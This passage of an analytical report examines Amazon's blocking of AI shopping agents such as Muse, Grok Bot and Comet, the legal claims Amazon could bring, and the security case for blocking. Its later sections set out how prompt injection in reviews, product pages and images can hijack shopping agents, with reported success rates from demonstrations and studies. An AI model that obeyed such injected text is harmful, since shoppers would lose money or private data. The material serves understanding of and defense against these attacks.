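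Amazon claimed that before the block, Muse had carried out shopping tasks in its store without disclosing that it was an agent or which company was behind it, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). Amazon has not published the number of orders, so it is hard to tell how much shopping the block interrupted.

### Amazon's complaints and Meta's answers

Fielding (2026), in *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*, summarized Amazon's position as a claim that Muse is a safety risk. Amazon's complaints were broader, and some concerned conduct more than safety.

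Meta wrote its launch post before the block and did not mention Amazon in it. The middle column below therefore contains what Meta had already published about Muse, not direct replies to Amazon.

| Amazon's complaint | What Meta had published | What outsiders have not checked |
|---|---|---|
| Meta did not tell Amazon that Muse would use its store | Nothing about giving stores notice | When the companies first spoke, and what Meta told Amazon |
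| Muse does not identify itself as an agent | Nothing about how Muse identifies itself to websites | What Muse sent with its requests to Amazon |
| Muse captures customers' login details | Passwords go into secure storage, and Muse uses them without seeing them | Whether the AI model can ever get at a stored password |
| Muse can reach account pages and order history | Users choose what Muse may access and can review its actions | What Meta keeps from those pages, and for how long |

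A column on the Chinese news site DoNews puts the lack of notice first among Amazon's reasons, but it is probably the weakest of them. Amazon's rules mainly require agents to identify themselves in each request, and Amazon plainly knew about Muse by the time it asked Meta to remove the store. The complaint about notice makes more sense alongside Amazon's comparison of agents to food delivery apps.

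The complaint about identification would be the easiest to check. Anyone with a website could send Muse to it and read the user-agent string in the server logs, as Wang and colleagues did with seven other agents. Meta's other agent, Manus, was already on Cloudflare's list of verified bots, so Meta could probably make Muse recognizable too.

If Amazon is right about the string, Muse broke a clear rule in the Conditions of Use. But labeling Muse's requests probably would not have been enough to end the block, because Amazon had asked Meta to remove the store from Muse, not to identify the agent.

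Amazon's statements and Meta's assurances about passwords are largely compatible, although TechSpot thinks they partly contradict each other. Amazon objects that Muse takes customers' credentials. Meta confirms that it stores them but says the AI model cannot see them. A customer could reasonably be satisfied with that, while Amazon could still dislike having its customers' passwords on another company's servers.

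Meta discloses in its launch post that Muse also stores passwords that people type into its browser themselves, but doesn't explain there whether Muse asks before saving them. A customer who sees Amazon's familiar login page may think that the password goes only to Amazon, as it would in an ordinary browser that doesn't save passwords.

Amazon complains that Muse can view a customer's account pages and purchase history, which it says "amounts to an undisclosed third party moving through customer accounts". According to Deutscher, Muse does this if the user prompts it to. An agent needs this access to find an order the customer wants to return, for example. So Amazon's objection is mainly that it doesn't know who is in the account and that Meta ends up holding the data, rather than that Muse looks through accounts against customers' wishes.

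Meta's promise to keep this data away from its advertising systems would matter a good deal to customers, since past purchases are useful for choosing ads, but outsiders cannot verify that Meta keeps it. Whether such risks justify excluding agents also depends on how well agents resist prompt injection.

Deutscher suggested that Meta might address Amazon's concerns to get the ban lifted, and noted that it was already working on stronger data protection. If Confidential VM works as Meta describes, it would help with the last two complaints, because Meta could no longer read stored logins or order histories. But Muse would still access Amazon from Meta's cloud without identifying itself and without Amazon's consent.

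Outside examinations have settled little so far. Inspecting the client code can reveal how Muse pays, but not how Meta's servers store an Amazon password. The draft technical paper that WIRED saw in advance and the planned audits both cover Confidential VM, not the Secure VM that people were using when Amazon blocked Muse.

Some of the missing tests would be fairly simple. A researcher could give Muse a made-up password for a test website, then hide text on one of its pages that tells the agent to repeat the password. If Muse did so, Meta's assurance would be false. If it didn't, the result would be encouraging but would not rule out other ways of getting the password. Checking what Meta's staff can read would be harder, because an outsider would need access to the company's systems.

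### What Grok Bot users reported

Grok Bot can place orders and return goods on shopping websites, according to *亚马逊封禁AI代理Grok Bot 马斯克快速回应：应做个竞品购物网站* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news service 财联社.

On October 15, an X user posted a screenshot complaining that Amazon had rejected his Grok Bot. 凤凰网 reported that he wanted the Bot to buy something when a warning about an unauthorized AI agent appeared. Afterwards the Bot could not open Amazon's website. 新智元's *马斯克：也许该给亚马逊添个对手，网友连名字都起好了* (2026) describes a post from the same day by nick, the user whose own Bot handled Amazon returns. He wrote that Amazon was stopping Grok Bot from placing orders, and asked whether people would switch stores for their AI assistant.

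The two articles may be about the same person, so they shouldn't count as independent reports. Still, if the returns Bot had been working, Amazon had either tolerated Grok Bot or failed to detect it for some of the two months since Grok Bot's launch.

The warning in the screenshot closely matches the September notice to Muse users. In both, Amazon objects to continued access by an unauthorized agent and refers to terms the customer has accepted. The match makes the report more believable, since Amazon probably shows the same message to users of any agent it detects. It isn't proof, because the Muse notice had been public for more than three weeks and a screenshot is easy to alter.

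Neither Amazon nor xAI appears to have confirmed the block. Some headlines were more definite than their articles. Sakshi Post's *Musk Hints at Amazon Rival After Grok Shopping Bots Are Blocked* (2026) presents the block as a fact in its title, but its summary attributes it to an X user's claim. 财联社 announces a ban in its headline and then cites user feedback.

Even a genuine screenshot would not show how far the block extends. Amazon may have decided to exclude Grok Bot as a product, or its detection system may have caught some Bots and missed others. 新智元 points out that a website's ordinary defences against bots may stop an agent even if the site doesn't specifically block AI. That explanation fits less well here because the warning mentions an AI agent, but the system that triggers the warning may not be able to identify which company made the agent.

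Amazon's complaints about Muse do not necessarily apply to Grok Bot. It is not known whether Amazon asked xAI to remove the store, or whether Grok Bot identifies itself. But Grok Bot keeps logins on its cloud computer, so Amazon could make a similar complaint about credentials.

### Elon Musk's replies

Musk answered the posts on X as though the block were real. He advised Grok Bot users to shop on other websites, where he thought they could find cheaper products. That advice is easy to follow when buying a water filter, but it doesn't help someone who wants an agent to return an Amazon purchase.

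Musk also wrote that perhaps his side should start a competitor to Amazon. Accounts differ on how this came up. Sakshi Post reported that the user had first proposed X Shop, a shopping platform where people could buy through AI assistants. In 新智元's more detailed version, Musk raised the idea of a competitor, and nick then suggested the name Grokazon, promised to sign up at once and hoped that X membership would include fast delivery.

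财联社 thought Musk might be considering an online store or only mocking Amazon. Mockery looks more likely so far, because 新智元 had seen no concrete plan as of November 21. A store that competed with Amazon would need goods, warehouses and delivery, or merchants who could supply them, and an agent provides none of these.

Musk's third reply concerned a flight booking, though it is sometimes told as part of the Amazon story. On October 15, another user wrote that he had sent Grok Bot a photo of his credit card and it had booked him the flight. Musk then promised that SpaceX, xAI's parent company, would cover all of a user's losses if Grok Bot bought the wrong thing or leaked the user's card details, according to 凤凰网.

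This broad promise could reassure shoppers who worry about an agent's mistakes, and it would put the cost of those mistakes on the company best placed to prevent them. But it is a post on X, not a set of terms, and it leaves open who decides whether a purchase was wrong, for example when Grok Bot books the flight the user asked for although a cheaper one was available. Users would also have to show that a stolen card number had leaked from Grok Bot and not from one of the many shops that had it.

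Meta was more cautious about the same risk. Muse is not supposed to receive card numbers, and Link's single-use numbers are of little use to a thief. A card photo in a chat with Grok Bot contains everything needed for further purchases, so the user depends much more on being compensated after a fraud.

### The claims about Google and OpenAI

Alongside these reports, claims have spread that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents next and that it has already sued over them.

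TechSpot put the first claim in its full headline on September 25. In the article, it wrote only that Amazon was "actively working to block" other agents, such as those from Google and OpenAI, and named no source for a new plan. Amazon's robots.txt entries are the best documented part of this work. Modern Retail reported new entries for Google in August 2025 and entries for several of OpenAI's programs in November 2025. These entries are only requests and were around a year old, so they were poor evidence of what Amazon would do next.

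There are also signs of actual blocking. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent could not shop on Amazon when a TechRadar reporter tried it. By November 21, according to 新智元, users were reporting that Amazon had stopped OpenAI's newer agents, Dots, and another agent, Instinct. OpenAI launched Dots only at the end of September, after TechSpot's article. These later reports make the prediction look better, at least for OpenAI, but they come from users and have the same weaknesses as the early reports about Grok Bot.

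The second claim is almost certainly wrong. 财联社 wrote that Amazon had sued over Google's and OpenAI's AI assistants and had separately sued Perplexity, but it gave no court, date or case number for the first two suits. Bloomberg Law and the court records document a lawsuit against Perplexity alone, and a suit against Google or OpenAI would have been major news. The same article says that Spotify, the music service, announced in September that all its online stores welcomed AI agents. The writer must have meant Shopify, which welcomed Muse that month, according to *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (Goswami, 2026). Perhaps the writer mistook reports of blocked agents for reports of lawsuits.

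### Talks between Amazon and Meta

Amazon was still blocking Muse on November 25, more than two months after the block began. That day, Herrera (2026) reported in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* that Meta and Amazon had met several times about a deal to connect Muse to Amazon's store. The report relies on unnamed people familiar with the talks, and both companies declined to comment. It was unclear whether they would reach an agreement, which both chief executives would probably need to approve.

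The main subjects were search results and advertising. Amazon worried that Muse would show people low-quality products, reduce its advertising revenue, and weaken its relationship with customers. The companies also had to decide how Muse would connect to the store, and that decision could settle most of Amazon's September complaints. If Muse used an interface that Amazon had built for it, Amazon would know the visitor was Muse, could limit which account pages it opened, and could let customers authorize it without giving Meta their passwords.

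Search results would be harder to agree on, because the companies would have to settle who ranks the products. If a shopper asked Muse for the best water filter under $40, Amazon might insist that Muse show the filters in Amazon's order, including the paid placements. Meta might want the full list so that Muse could rank them using information about the user. Either arrangement would work technically, but the shopper might get a different answer under each.

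Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said at a Semafor conference in November that Amazon had not ruled out admitting outside agents, but that they would have to offer a "fair exchange of value". His statement is also evidence that Amazon had not decided to ban Google's and OpenAI's agents permanently.

No published account describes Meta changing Muse to get past the block, as Amazon accused Perplexity of doing with Comet within a day. Meta had less reason to try while it was negotiating. People can still ask Muse for advice and then place the Amazon order themselves, which is closer to how most shoppers use AI. Kitson wrote in September that shoppers mainly had agents research products and then decided for themselves what to buy.

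No comparable talks between Amazon and xAI have been reported, and the main evidence about Grok Bot dates from mid-October. Amazon never announced that block and could have widened, narrowed or dropped it since then without saying so.

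## Legal claims still open to Amazon

Amazon can block an agent on its own, but it needs a court order to make the agent's maker stop trying to access its site or pay compensation. To get that order, Amazon needs a legal claim that a judge will accept.

A CFAA claim no longer looks promising against Comet, but it might still work against a cloud-hosted agent. Amazon can also bring contract and tort claims, which the appeals judges left open. Kaba had already warned Perplexity in a letter of October 2025 that the letter did not list all of Amazon's claims.

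### The CFAA and cloud-hosted agents

Muse and Grok Bot browse from Meta's and xAI's own machines, which contact Amazon directly. No court has ruled on either product, so any answer about who accesses the store is a prediction based on the Perplexity case.

The argument against the makers starts from the judges' remark that direct contact with the store, or greater control by the maker, might change the result. MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban* reported Amazon's argument that Perplexity could not deny accessing the store, just as an arsonist could not blame the postman for a mail bomb. The judges did not accept this for Comet, which reaches the store through the customer's browser. A cloud-hosted agent reaches the store without going through that browser.

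Amazon's second argument is that the shopping agent sometimes chooses the store. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* quotes Amazon's petition for a rehearing, which gives the example of a user who types only "order paper towels". In that example, Perplexity's software decides to enter Amazon's store, submits the stored login and clicks through the secured pages. Amazon wrote that such a user "never chose to visit the Amazon store". The court refused the rehearing, but the argument could be stronger against an agent maker whose own servers store the login and send the requests. It fails when the customer names Amazon, so the legal outcome might differ from one order to the next.

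Meta's best reply is that Muse's virtual machine is the user's own computer in all but location. Many employees work on a remote desktop, a computer in a data centre that they control from a screen at home. If one of them buys paper towels on Amazon, the employee, not the company that rents out the desktop, is visiting the store. The judges also reasoned that software is not a person and that courts should be slow to turn shoppers into accomplices under a criminal law. Both reasons apply to Muse as much as to Comet.

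The comparison fails because the user doesn't choose the clicks made by a shopping agent. On a remote desktop, the employee chooses the clicks and the provider's machine sends them. With Comet, Perplexity's servers choose them and the customer's machine sends them. With Muse, Meta's systems do both, so a court could follow the August ruling closely and still find that Meta accessed Amazon. That seems the more likely result, though it is far from certain.

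Lawyers have drawn the same lesson. WSGR Data Advisor, a blog by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, tells agent makers to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their agents use. Ropes & Gray thinks agents are less likely to raise CFAA concerns if they contact websites through the user's device. Meta and xAI could not easily follow this advice, because their agents are meant to keep working when the shopper's phone is off.

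Even if Meta accesses the store, Amazon still has to prove the rest of its claim. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) observes that the Perplexity ruling depended on who was entering the site, while earlier cases depended on whether access was open or blocked. Amazon could argue that it blocked Meta's access when it asked Meta to remove the store from Muse. Under *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a direct refusal of that kind overrides the customers' permission.

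This claim may cover less than two weeks of unauthorized visits. Muse launched on September 8, and no published account describes Meta getting past the block of September 20. The claim would also cover only visits after Amazon's request, whose date is not public. Amazon's position against xAI is even less clear, because there is no public record of a request to xAI.

Amazon would also need to show at least $5,000 in losses. Kaba's letter cites *Apple v. NSO Group*, a 2024 decision in which a California federal court counted as loss the staff time Apple spent investigating attacks and developing security patches. Apple was repairing its defences after intrusions by NSO's spyware, whereas Amazon's staff were mostly identifying a shopper's software. But the letter also cites *Meta v. BrandTotal*, which Perplexity favours on the question of access, and in which the judge refused to rule out investigation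 costs as a loss.

### Breach of contract by the customer

A contract claim does not depend on whether access was authorized. Amazon would have to show that the customer agreed to the Conditions of Use and broke them, and that the breach caused a loss.

The breach may be the easiest part to prove if the agent did not identify itself. *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment*, a 2010 Ninth Circuit decision, is also a helpful precedent for Amazon. MDY sold Glider, a program that played the online game World of Warcraft for people while they were away. Blizzard's terms banned such programs, and the judges treated players who used Glider as having broken their contract.

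Amazon might claim a second breach under the older clause against gathering data with robots. According to Constantin, Amazon accuses Muse of scraping account data as well as hiding its identity. A customer could answer that the agent read only the customer's own orders, which Amazon lets the customer see.

Agreement is a little harder to prove. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce terms that a website had mentioned in tiny grey print. Sheridan and colleagues therefore advise retailers to ban automated agents explicitly and make the request for consent conspicuous. Amazon's notice to Muse users helps its case, because a customer who has read the notice can hardly claim not to know the rule.

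The claim's weakest point is the size of Amazon's loss. Kaba complained that Comet does not offer customers the option to add a product to a delivery already on its way. Amazon may then have to send a second parcel, which would probably cost only a few dollars. Contract law normally compensates for the actual loss, so suing one customer would cost Amazon far more than it could recover.

### Breach of contract by the agent's maker

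A maker is a more attractive defendant than a user, because one judgment against it could cover all its users. The elements are the same, but Amazon has to show that the maker itself agreed to the Conditions.

A website can lose on hacking law and still stop another company through its contract, as LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ shows. After hiQ won its CFAA appeal, the trial judge found that it had breached LinkedIn's User Agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles. Ropes & Gray notes that the case ended in LinkedIn's favour, with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction. The two companies agreed to those terms, so the $500,000 is not a judge's estimate of LinkedIn's loss.

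Amazon would struggle to show that Perplexity agreed to its terms, because Comet works through shoppers' own browsers and accounts. Amazon could point to the accounts that Perplexity managed for Buy with Pro, but it would have to explain why an agreement made through those accounts also covers Comet, a different product.

Meta is more exposed. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), a federal appeals court in New York held that a company had accepted a website's terms by continuing to take data from the site while knowing those terms. Meta's servers contact Amazon, and Meta must have known about the Conditions by the time Amazon complained. Under the court's reasoning, each later visit could count as acceptance.

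Meta could reply that Muse visits Amazon on behalf of a customer who already has a contract with it. A human assistant who places an order in an employer's name does not normally become a party to the sale. This argument is good for the purchase itself but less convincing for the rules on how software must behave, since Meta, not the customer, decides whether Muse identifies itself.

A maker might also argue that copyright law bars Amazon's claim. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in San Francisco rejected X's contract claims over scraped posts, partly because X was trying to control the copying of material whose copyright belonged to its users. That reasoning could defeat a claim about an agent copying product reviews, but it is much less relevant to a rule that an agent must identify itself.

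### Ticketmaster v. RMG

The closest precedent for a store suing the maker of buying software is *Ticketmaster v. RMG Technologies*. RMG supplied ticket brokers with a program that searched Ticketmaster's website, requested tickets much faster than a person could, and got past the site's CAPTCHAs. In October 2007, a federal court in Los Angeles granted Ticketmaster a preliminary injunction against RMG.

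Ticketmaster won without the CFAA, because the judge thought it had not shown the $5,000 loss the law requires. She found that it was likely to succeed on its contract and copyright claims. RMG had itself used the website and knew of its terms, which banned automated programs. The judge also found that RMG had likely violated the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids supplying tools to get around technical measures that protect copyrighted works. She considered the CAPTCHA such a measure.

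Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, sees two ways to connect this case with the Perplexity ruling. If the user is the one who acts, perhaps Ticketmaster should have been able to sue only the brokers. Or perhaps *RMG* means that Amazon should win against Perplexity, but under other laws. The second reading fits both decisions better, because the appeals court ruled only on the meaning of "access" in two statutes.

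Amazon could not simply copy Ticketmaster's case, though, because a later ruling weakened the copyright claim. The judge in 2007 reasoned that a browser copies each page it displays, so anyone who broke the website's terms was copying without a licence. In 2010, the Ninth Circuit held in *MDY* that breaking a website's rule infringes copyright only if the rule concerns something copyright protects, such as copying. A rule that an agent must identify itself doesn't concern anything copyright protects, so breaking it would not be infringement.

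The DMCA claim is stronger, because the *MDY* judges upheld part of Blizzard's DMCA claim. Amazon alleges that Perplexity released a new version of Comet to get past Amazon's barrier, which resembles what RMG did with the CAPTCHA. But Amazon has to show that the barrier controlled access to copyrighted works. The barrier protected customers' accounts, which contain information such as addresses and past orders. That information is mostly fact, which copyright does not protect. Product photographs and descriptions would be better examples of copyrighted works, but anyone can see most of them without an account.

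The harm was also easier to recognize in 2007, because each ticket a broker's program took was one a fan could not buy. By contrast, when an agent orders a water filter, Amazon makes a sale to somebody who wanted the filter.

### Interference with customers' contracts

If customers break the Conditions by using an unlabelled agent, Amazon could sue the agent's maker for interference with contract, even if the maker never agreed to the Conditions. Amazon would have to prove that it had a valid contract with its customer, that the maker knew of it, and that the maker intentionally caused a breach that harmed Amazon. Some states, including Amazon's home state of Washington, also require an improper purpose or improper means.

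*MDY* is again the nearest precedent, and its facts are very similar. Blizzard used a detection program to find and ban most of Glider's users in September 2005. MDY then reprogrammed Glider to avoid detection. The Ninth Circuit, applying Arizona law, found that Blizzard had proved every element of its claim except that MDY's conduct was improper, and left that question for a trial.

Amazon could make almost the same argument about Comet. Perplexity knew about Amazon's agent terms because Amazon sent them in early August 2025. If Amazon can prove that the August 20 update was a deliberate response to its barrier, it will also have good evidence of intent. This may be Amazon's best claim against a local browser agent, because it does not depend on whose computer sends the requests.

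The claim's weak point is impropriety. Courts weigh the maker's motive and the public interest, among other things. Blizzard said it had received about 465,000 complaints about bots, which gave their users an advantage over people playing the game themselves. Perplexity says that Amazon has not produced any customer complaints about the Assistant. The appeals judges' concern for consumer choice would also help Perplexity, although they expressed it about a different claim. But a jury might dislike an agent that pretended to be Chrome, because disguise looks worse than open refusal.

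### Trespass to chattels

Trespass to chattels is an old tort against interfering with another person's movable property, and courts have extended it to computer systems. Amazon would have to show that the agent's maker intentionally interfered with its servers without consent and that the interference caused harm.

Websites once found this fairly easy. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a company that compared auctions sent eBay about 100,000 requests a day, less than 2% of eBay's traffic. A federal judge in California ordered it to stop, reasoning that eBay's system would suffer if many other companies did the same.

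The California Supreme Court made the claim much harder to prove in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Hamidi, a former employee, had sent emails criticizing Intel to thousands of its staff. The court held that Intel had to show that the emails had damaged its computers or made them work less well, and that distraction among its employees did not count. Intel also could not rely on the time it had spent trying to block the messages, because efforts to prevent a harm do not count as the harm itself.

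That last point is a serious problem for Amazon, because its best documented loss is the time its employees spent detecting and blocking Comet. Those hours might meet the CFAA's loss requirement without supporting a trespass claim. A shopper's agent also loads roughly the same pages the shopper would have loaded, so it adds little strain on Amazon's servers. Amazon could revive the *eBay* argument if millions of agents began checking its prices every few minutes, but it has not published evidence of any slowdown.

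On any of these claims, Amazon would have to show irreparable harm to get another preliminary injunction, though not to win damages at trial. The appeals judges found its earlier evidence of harm thin. Sheridan and colleagues advise retailers to keep records of data-security problems, business disruption and attempts to get around blocks. Amazon could use such records to support any of the claims.

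### What customers risk

A customer who uses a forbidden agent is much more likely to have their account closed than to lose a lawsuit. Amazon can close an account at its discretion, without first proving a loss. The customer may then lose access to ebooks and films bought through the account, as well as the ability to shop with it.

Amazon seems to have used this power sparingly, and the IAPP's account suggests it reversed its early suspensions of Comet users. Amazon is not known to have sued a shopper for using an agent, and it has good commercial reasons not to. Since August 2026, it would also have to arbitrate most such claims, probably one customer at a time.

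The August ruling left open possible CFAA claims against customers, though an ordinary shopper with a valid account would have a good defence. The risk would be greater for someone who saw Amazon's notice and then altered the agent to get past the block, because Amazon could argue that it had refused that person directly.

### Legislation and rules on customers' agents

New legislation could settle much of this. According to Sheridan and colleagues, Judge Hinderaker, one of the three appeals judges, noted that Congress did not design the 1986 CFAA for AI agents and warned of unintended consequences if courts stretched it. In August 2026, Ropes & Gray reported growing interest in federal and state legislation on agents but named no bill.

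Congress has already acted against ticket-buying software. The Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016 bans getting around the technical controls that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits. A later proposal, the Stopping Grinch Bots Act, would have applied a similar ban to goods in online stores. Its sponsors wanted to stop resellers from buying up scarce toys, but a broadly worded ban could also apply to an agent that buys a single water filter for its user.

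European banking law takes the opposite approach. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, customers have a right to let a licensed outside company view their online payment accounts or start payments from them. The bank cannot require a contract with that company first. The company must identify itself to the bank, which may refuse access only for justified reasons related to fraud or unauthorized use.

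A similar rule for shopping would give Amazon the identification it asks for and stop it from refusing agents without a reason. However, the directive covers payment accounts and gives nobody a right to send an agent into a store. Lawmakers who wanted to copy it would have to decide who licenses the agents, and whether a shop that a customer can leave at any time should have the same duties as a bank that holds the customer's money.

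## The security and privacy case for blocking agents

Amazon blocked Muse over security, privacy and transparency concerns, as Bishop reported, and it had complained about Comet on similar grounds a year earlier. It argues that criminals can hijack shopping agents, and that the agents expose logins and payment details, let another company read customers' accounts, and make shopping worse. Published tests strongly support the claim about hijacking. Whether the other claims are true depends more on how each agent works.

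### How a product page can mislead an agent

An AI model receives the shopper's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text. Educated Guesswork explains that the model has no reliable way to tell instructions from information. Anyone who can add text to a page can therefore try to give the agent orders, an attack called prompt injection. On Amazon, sellers supply the descriptions and photographs, and customers write the reviews, so an attacker needs no special access. The attacker may also be able to hide the text from human readers or put it inside an image.

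Suppose a shopper asks an agent for a water filter under $40, and one of the reviews it reads contains an attacker's instruction. The agent might recommend the attacker's filter, order three, or reveal something from the shopper's account. The shopper may notice only a slightly odd purchase.

An attack can also start on another website, for example if a forum post causes the agent to open Amazon and place an order. Educated Guesswork suggests that browser makers could limit such attacks by separating what an agent reads on one site from its logins on another. Attacks from Amazon's own pages are harder to stop in the browser, because the agent has to read those pages and act on them. But Amazon hosts those pages, so it can look for suspicious text before an agent reads it.

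### The 2025 demonstrations against Comet

Amazon relied on outside research when it first accused Comet of being unsafe. Kaba's letter cited two press articles about work by Brave, which makes a rival browser, and by security researchers.

In August 2025, Brave showed that hidden text on a web page could take control of Comet when the user asked only for a summary of the page. According to *Building Browser Agents* (2025), Comet could be made to fetch one-time passwords from the user's email or open banking websites. In a test by the security firm Guardio, Comet followed a link in an obvious phishing email and asked the user for bank login details. In October, the security firm LayerX described CometJacking, an attack in which one click on a malicious link could make Comet's assistant steal data.

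These demonstrations proved that the attacks were possible but did not measure how often they would work, and they did not start from Amazon's pages. Perplexity's record on fixing the flaws is unclear. Brave reported its finding in July 2025 and by mid-August believed Perplexity had fixed the flaw, but further tests showed the fix was incomplete. LayerX said Perplexity had dismissed its report as having no security impact. Perplexity later told the appeals court that it had dealt with the reported risks.

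Outsiders had little evidence to check this against. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents on the market, found no published safety evaluation of Comet's agent and no third-party testing. It also found that Comet does not ask for approval once it has started a task. Perplexity told the court that customers must approve a purchase, so either the two accounts conflict or purchases are an exception.

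### How often attacks succeed

*Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has since measured attack success rates in a working imitation of an online store. The attackers could change only what an ordinary seller or reviewer controls, such as reviews, ratings and product descriptions. The researchers tested two open-source browser agents, each with two AI models, and ran every attack three times.

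Attacks hidden in the store's content succeeded in 42% to 69% of runs, depending on the agent and model. Attacks aimed at the shopper succeeded about half the time, and in more than 80% of those runs the agent still did the shopper's task largely as asked, so the shopper might never suspect anything. Attempts to extract order or payment data succeeded less often than attacks with any other objective, which somewhat weakens Amazon's privacy argument.

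The attackers got the agents to buy their product in 71% to 79% of runs when it was in the category the shopper had asked for, but in only about 30% when it was in another. Changing a product photograph could be enough to sway an agent. In a small test with three packs of Diet Pepsi, adding false promotional claims to one pack's picture raised its share of the agent's choices from 10% to 77%.

The study did not include Comet, Muse or Grok Bot, and the AI models it used, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were more than a year old by the time Amazon blocked Grok Bot. *Voluntary Servitude* (2026) provides more direct evidence about Comet. The researchers put a manipulated review page on their own website and asked four commercial browser agents for a recommendation, testing each agent 20 times on each of two attacks. Comet resisted a conventional prompt injection every time, but a newer attack made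 it choose the attacker's product in 12 of 20 trials. The newer attack also worked on Microsoft's Edge in all 20 trials.

With only 20 trials, Comet's true rate could plausibly be from about 40% to almost 80%. The agents also only had to recommend a product, not buy one. Still, the result shows that Comet's defences in late 2026 stopped a familiar attack but not an unfamiliar one.

Attackers can manipulate an agent without giving it instructions. In *AgentLAB* (2026), persuasive claims in search results and on product pages led a shopping agent meant to be frugal to choose items two to three times as expensive. Ordinary advertising works on people in much the same way, so an agent swayed by such claims isn't necessarily worse than the customer it replaces.

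### Real attacks and imperfect defences

Attackers have already put such text on real websites. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study by Perplexity and two universities, examined pages that a browser agent in public use had read between September 2025 and September 2026. It found apparent injections on about 58,000 of roughly 1.1 million pages. The study started from pages that already looked suspicious, so the rate across the whole web must be much lower. Because it replaced real brands with invented ones, the published data can't show whether any of the pages came from Amazon.

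When the researchers replayed a sample of the real attacks unchanged against seven AI models, between 0.5% and 4% succeeded. They then had a program revise each attack up to 64 times based on the agent's reaction. The success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant model, and to 95% against the least resistant. An attacker who writes a review can't watch a stranger's agent read it, but could install the same agent and test the attack on a private page first.

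Attacks that had to change something, such as a file or a message, succeeded less often than those that only had to distort the agent's answer (8% versus 41% against Claude Sonnet 5). Attackers may therefore find it harder to make an agent buy something unwanted than to make it give bad advice, at least with the better models.

The agent's maker can screen pages for injections before the agent reads them, but this causes false alarms. The most accurate general-purpose model in the study wrongly flagged about 14% of harmless pages. Perplexity's own small detector wrongly flagged 1.35% when it read a page's code, and more in other formats. If an agent opened 20 harmless pages per shopping trip and each page carried the same independent risk, even the 1.35% rate would produce a false alarm on about one trip in four.

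A model may also obey an attack that it can recognize. In about three quarters of the cases where a model obeyed an injection during a task, the same model had identified it as an attack in a separate test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, accordingly recommends several layers of protection in its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), which also lists unsolved technical problems.

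### Where the customer's data goes

Amazon's privacy complaint covers several kinds of data, which Comet handles differently. Comet stores login details on the customer's device, as TechSpot's *Amazon warns Perplexity with cease-and-desist over AI shopping agent* reported, but Perplexity can still see a customer's orders in Comet's screenshots.

The table shows the likely routes for the two agents whose makers have described them in some detail.

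| Data | Comet (local) | Muse (cloud-hosted) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon password | Stored on the customer's device and sent from there to Amazon | Stored on a machine in Meta's cloud and sent from there to Amazon |
| Card already saved with Amazon | Stays with Amazon, which normally displays only the last digits | The same |
| New card number | Goes from the browser to Amazon, but could appear in a screenshot | Link can supply a single-use number instead |
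| Order history | Reaches Perplexity in screenshots if the Assistant opens those pages | Reaches Meta's cloud if Muse opens those pages |

The claim about passwords is therefore stronger against Muse, though both companies may receive order histories. Meta's policy forbids the company to look at the data on a user's machine, but customers have to trust Meta to follow it, just as they have to trust Perplexity about its use of screenshots.

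Protecting the password does little against a hijacked agent that is already logged in. Educated Guesswork writes that an agent with access to all of the browser's passwords and cookies is "basically the user".

An agent may also have access to much more than the Amazon account. Comet runs in the same browser as the customer's other open tabs, and Search Engine Journal reported that Brave's attack reached data in them. Muse can connect to email, calendars and financial apps, according to SiliconANGLE. A malicious review on Amazon could therefore lead to a loss outside Amazon, and a malicious email could lead to an unwanted Amazon order.

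### Prices, delivery and the shopping experience

Amazon's complaint about quality is less specific. In November 2025, it described Comet's service as a "significantly degraded shopping and customer service experience". PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* quotes details including a lack of personalized recommendations and delivery that "may not be the fastest" available.

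Shopping agents do make mistakes, but Comet and Muse are unlikely to get prices wrong for one commonly cited reason, which is reading outdated pages. They open Amazon's live pages in a browser, so they should see the same price as the customer. *As AI shopping agents proliferate, both retailers and consumers have concerns* (Parisi, 2026) quotes a search consultant who blames wrong prices on agents that read stored copies of product pages, which can be hours old. He says some prices change 40 to 60 times a day, and customers then complain to the retailer. Blocking Comet and Muse could make wrong prices more common if they then answer questions about Amazon from older copies.

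A missing recommendation doesn't always hurt the shopper. Someone who asks for a specific filter may be happy not to see others, and someone who cares most about price may prefer slower delivery. An agent causes harm if it ignores what the customer asked for, but Amazon's public statements don't include figures on how often this happens.

### The missing evidence of harm

No published case shows an outside agent causing an Amazon customer to lose money or private data. According to MediaPost, Perplexity cited the lack of customer complaints in its appeal and said that after eight months Amazon had produced no survey showing damage to its reputation or data showing lost sales.

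Judge Chesney's findings of harm and loss in March 2026 did not fill this gap, because neither required a customer to have suffered anything.

The lack of known victims is only weak evidence that agents are safe. Few people used Comet while it cost $200 a month, and Muse was in Amazon's store for less than two weeks. A successful attack might also look like an ordinary bad purchase, especially if the agent did not identify itself. But Amazon is better placed than anyone to find such cases because it has the order records, complaints and refunds, and it had a strong reason to show the courts any harm it found.

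### Who should decide about the risk

Perplexity's main reply is that customers have the right to choose their own help. In its blog post, quoted by Customer Experience Dive, it accused Amazon of not believing in "your right to hire labor, to have an assistant". People already let browsers see every page they open and let password managers hold their logins. Meta said Muse was due to work with one such password manager, 1Password.

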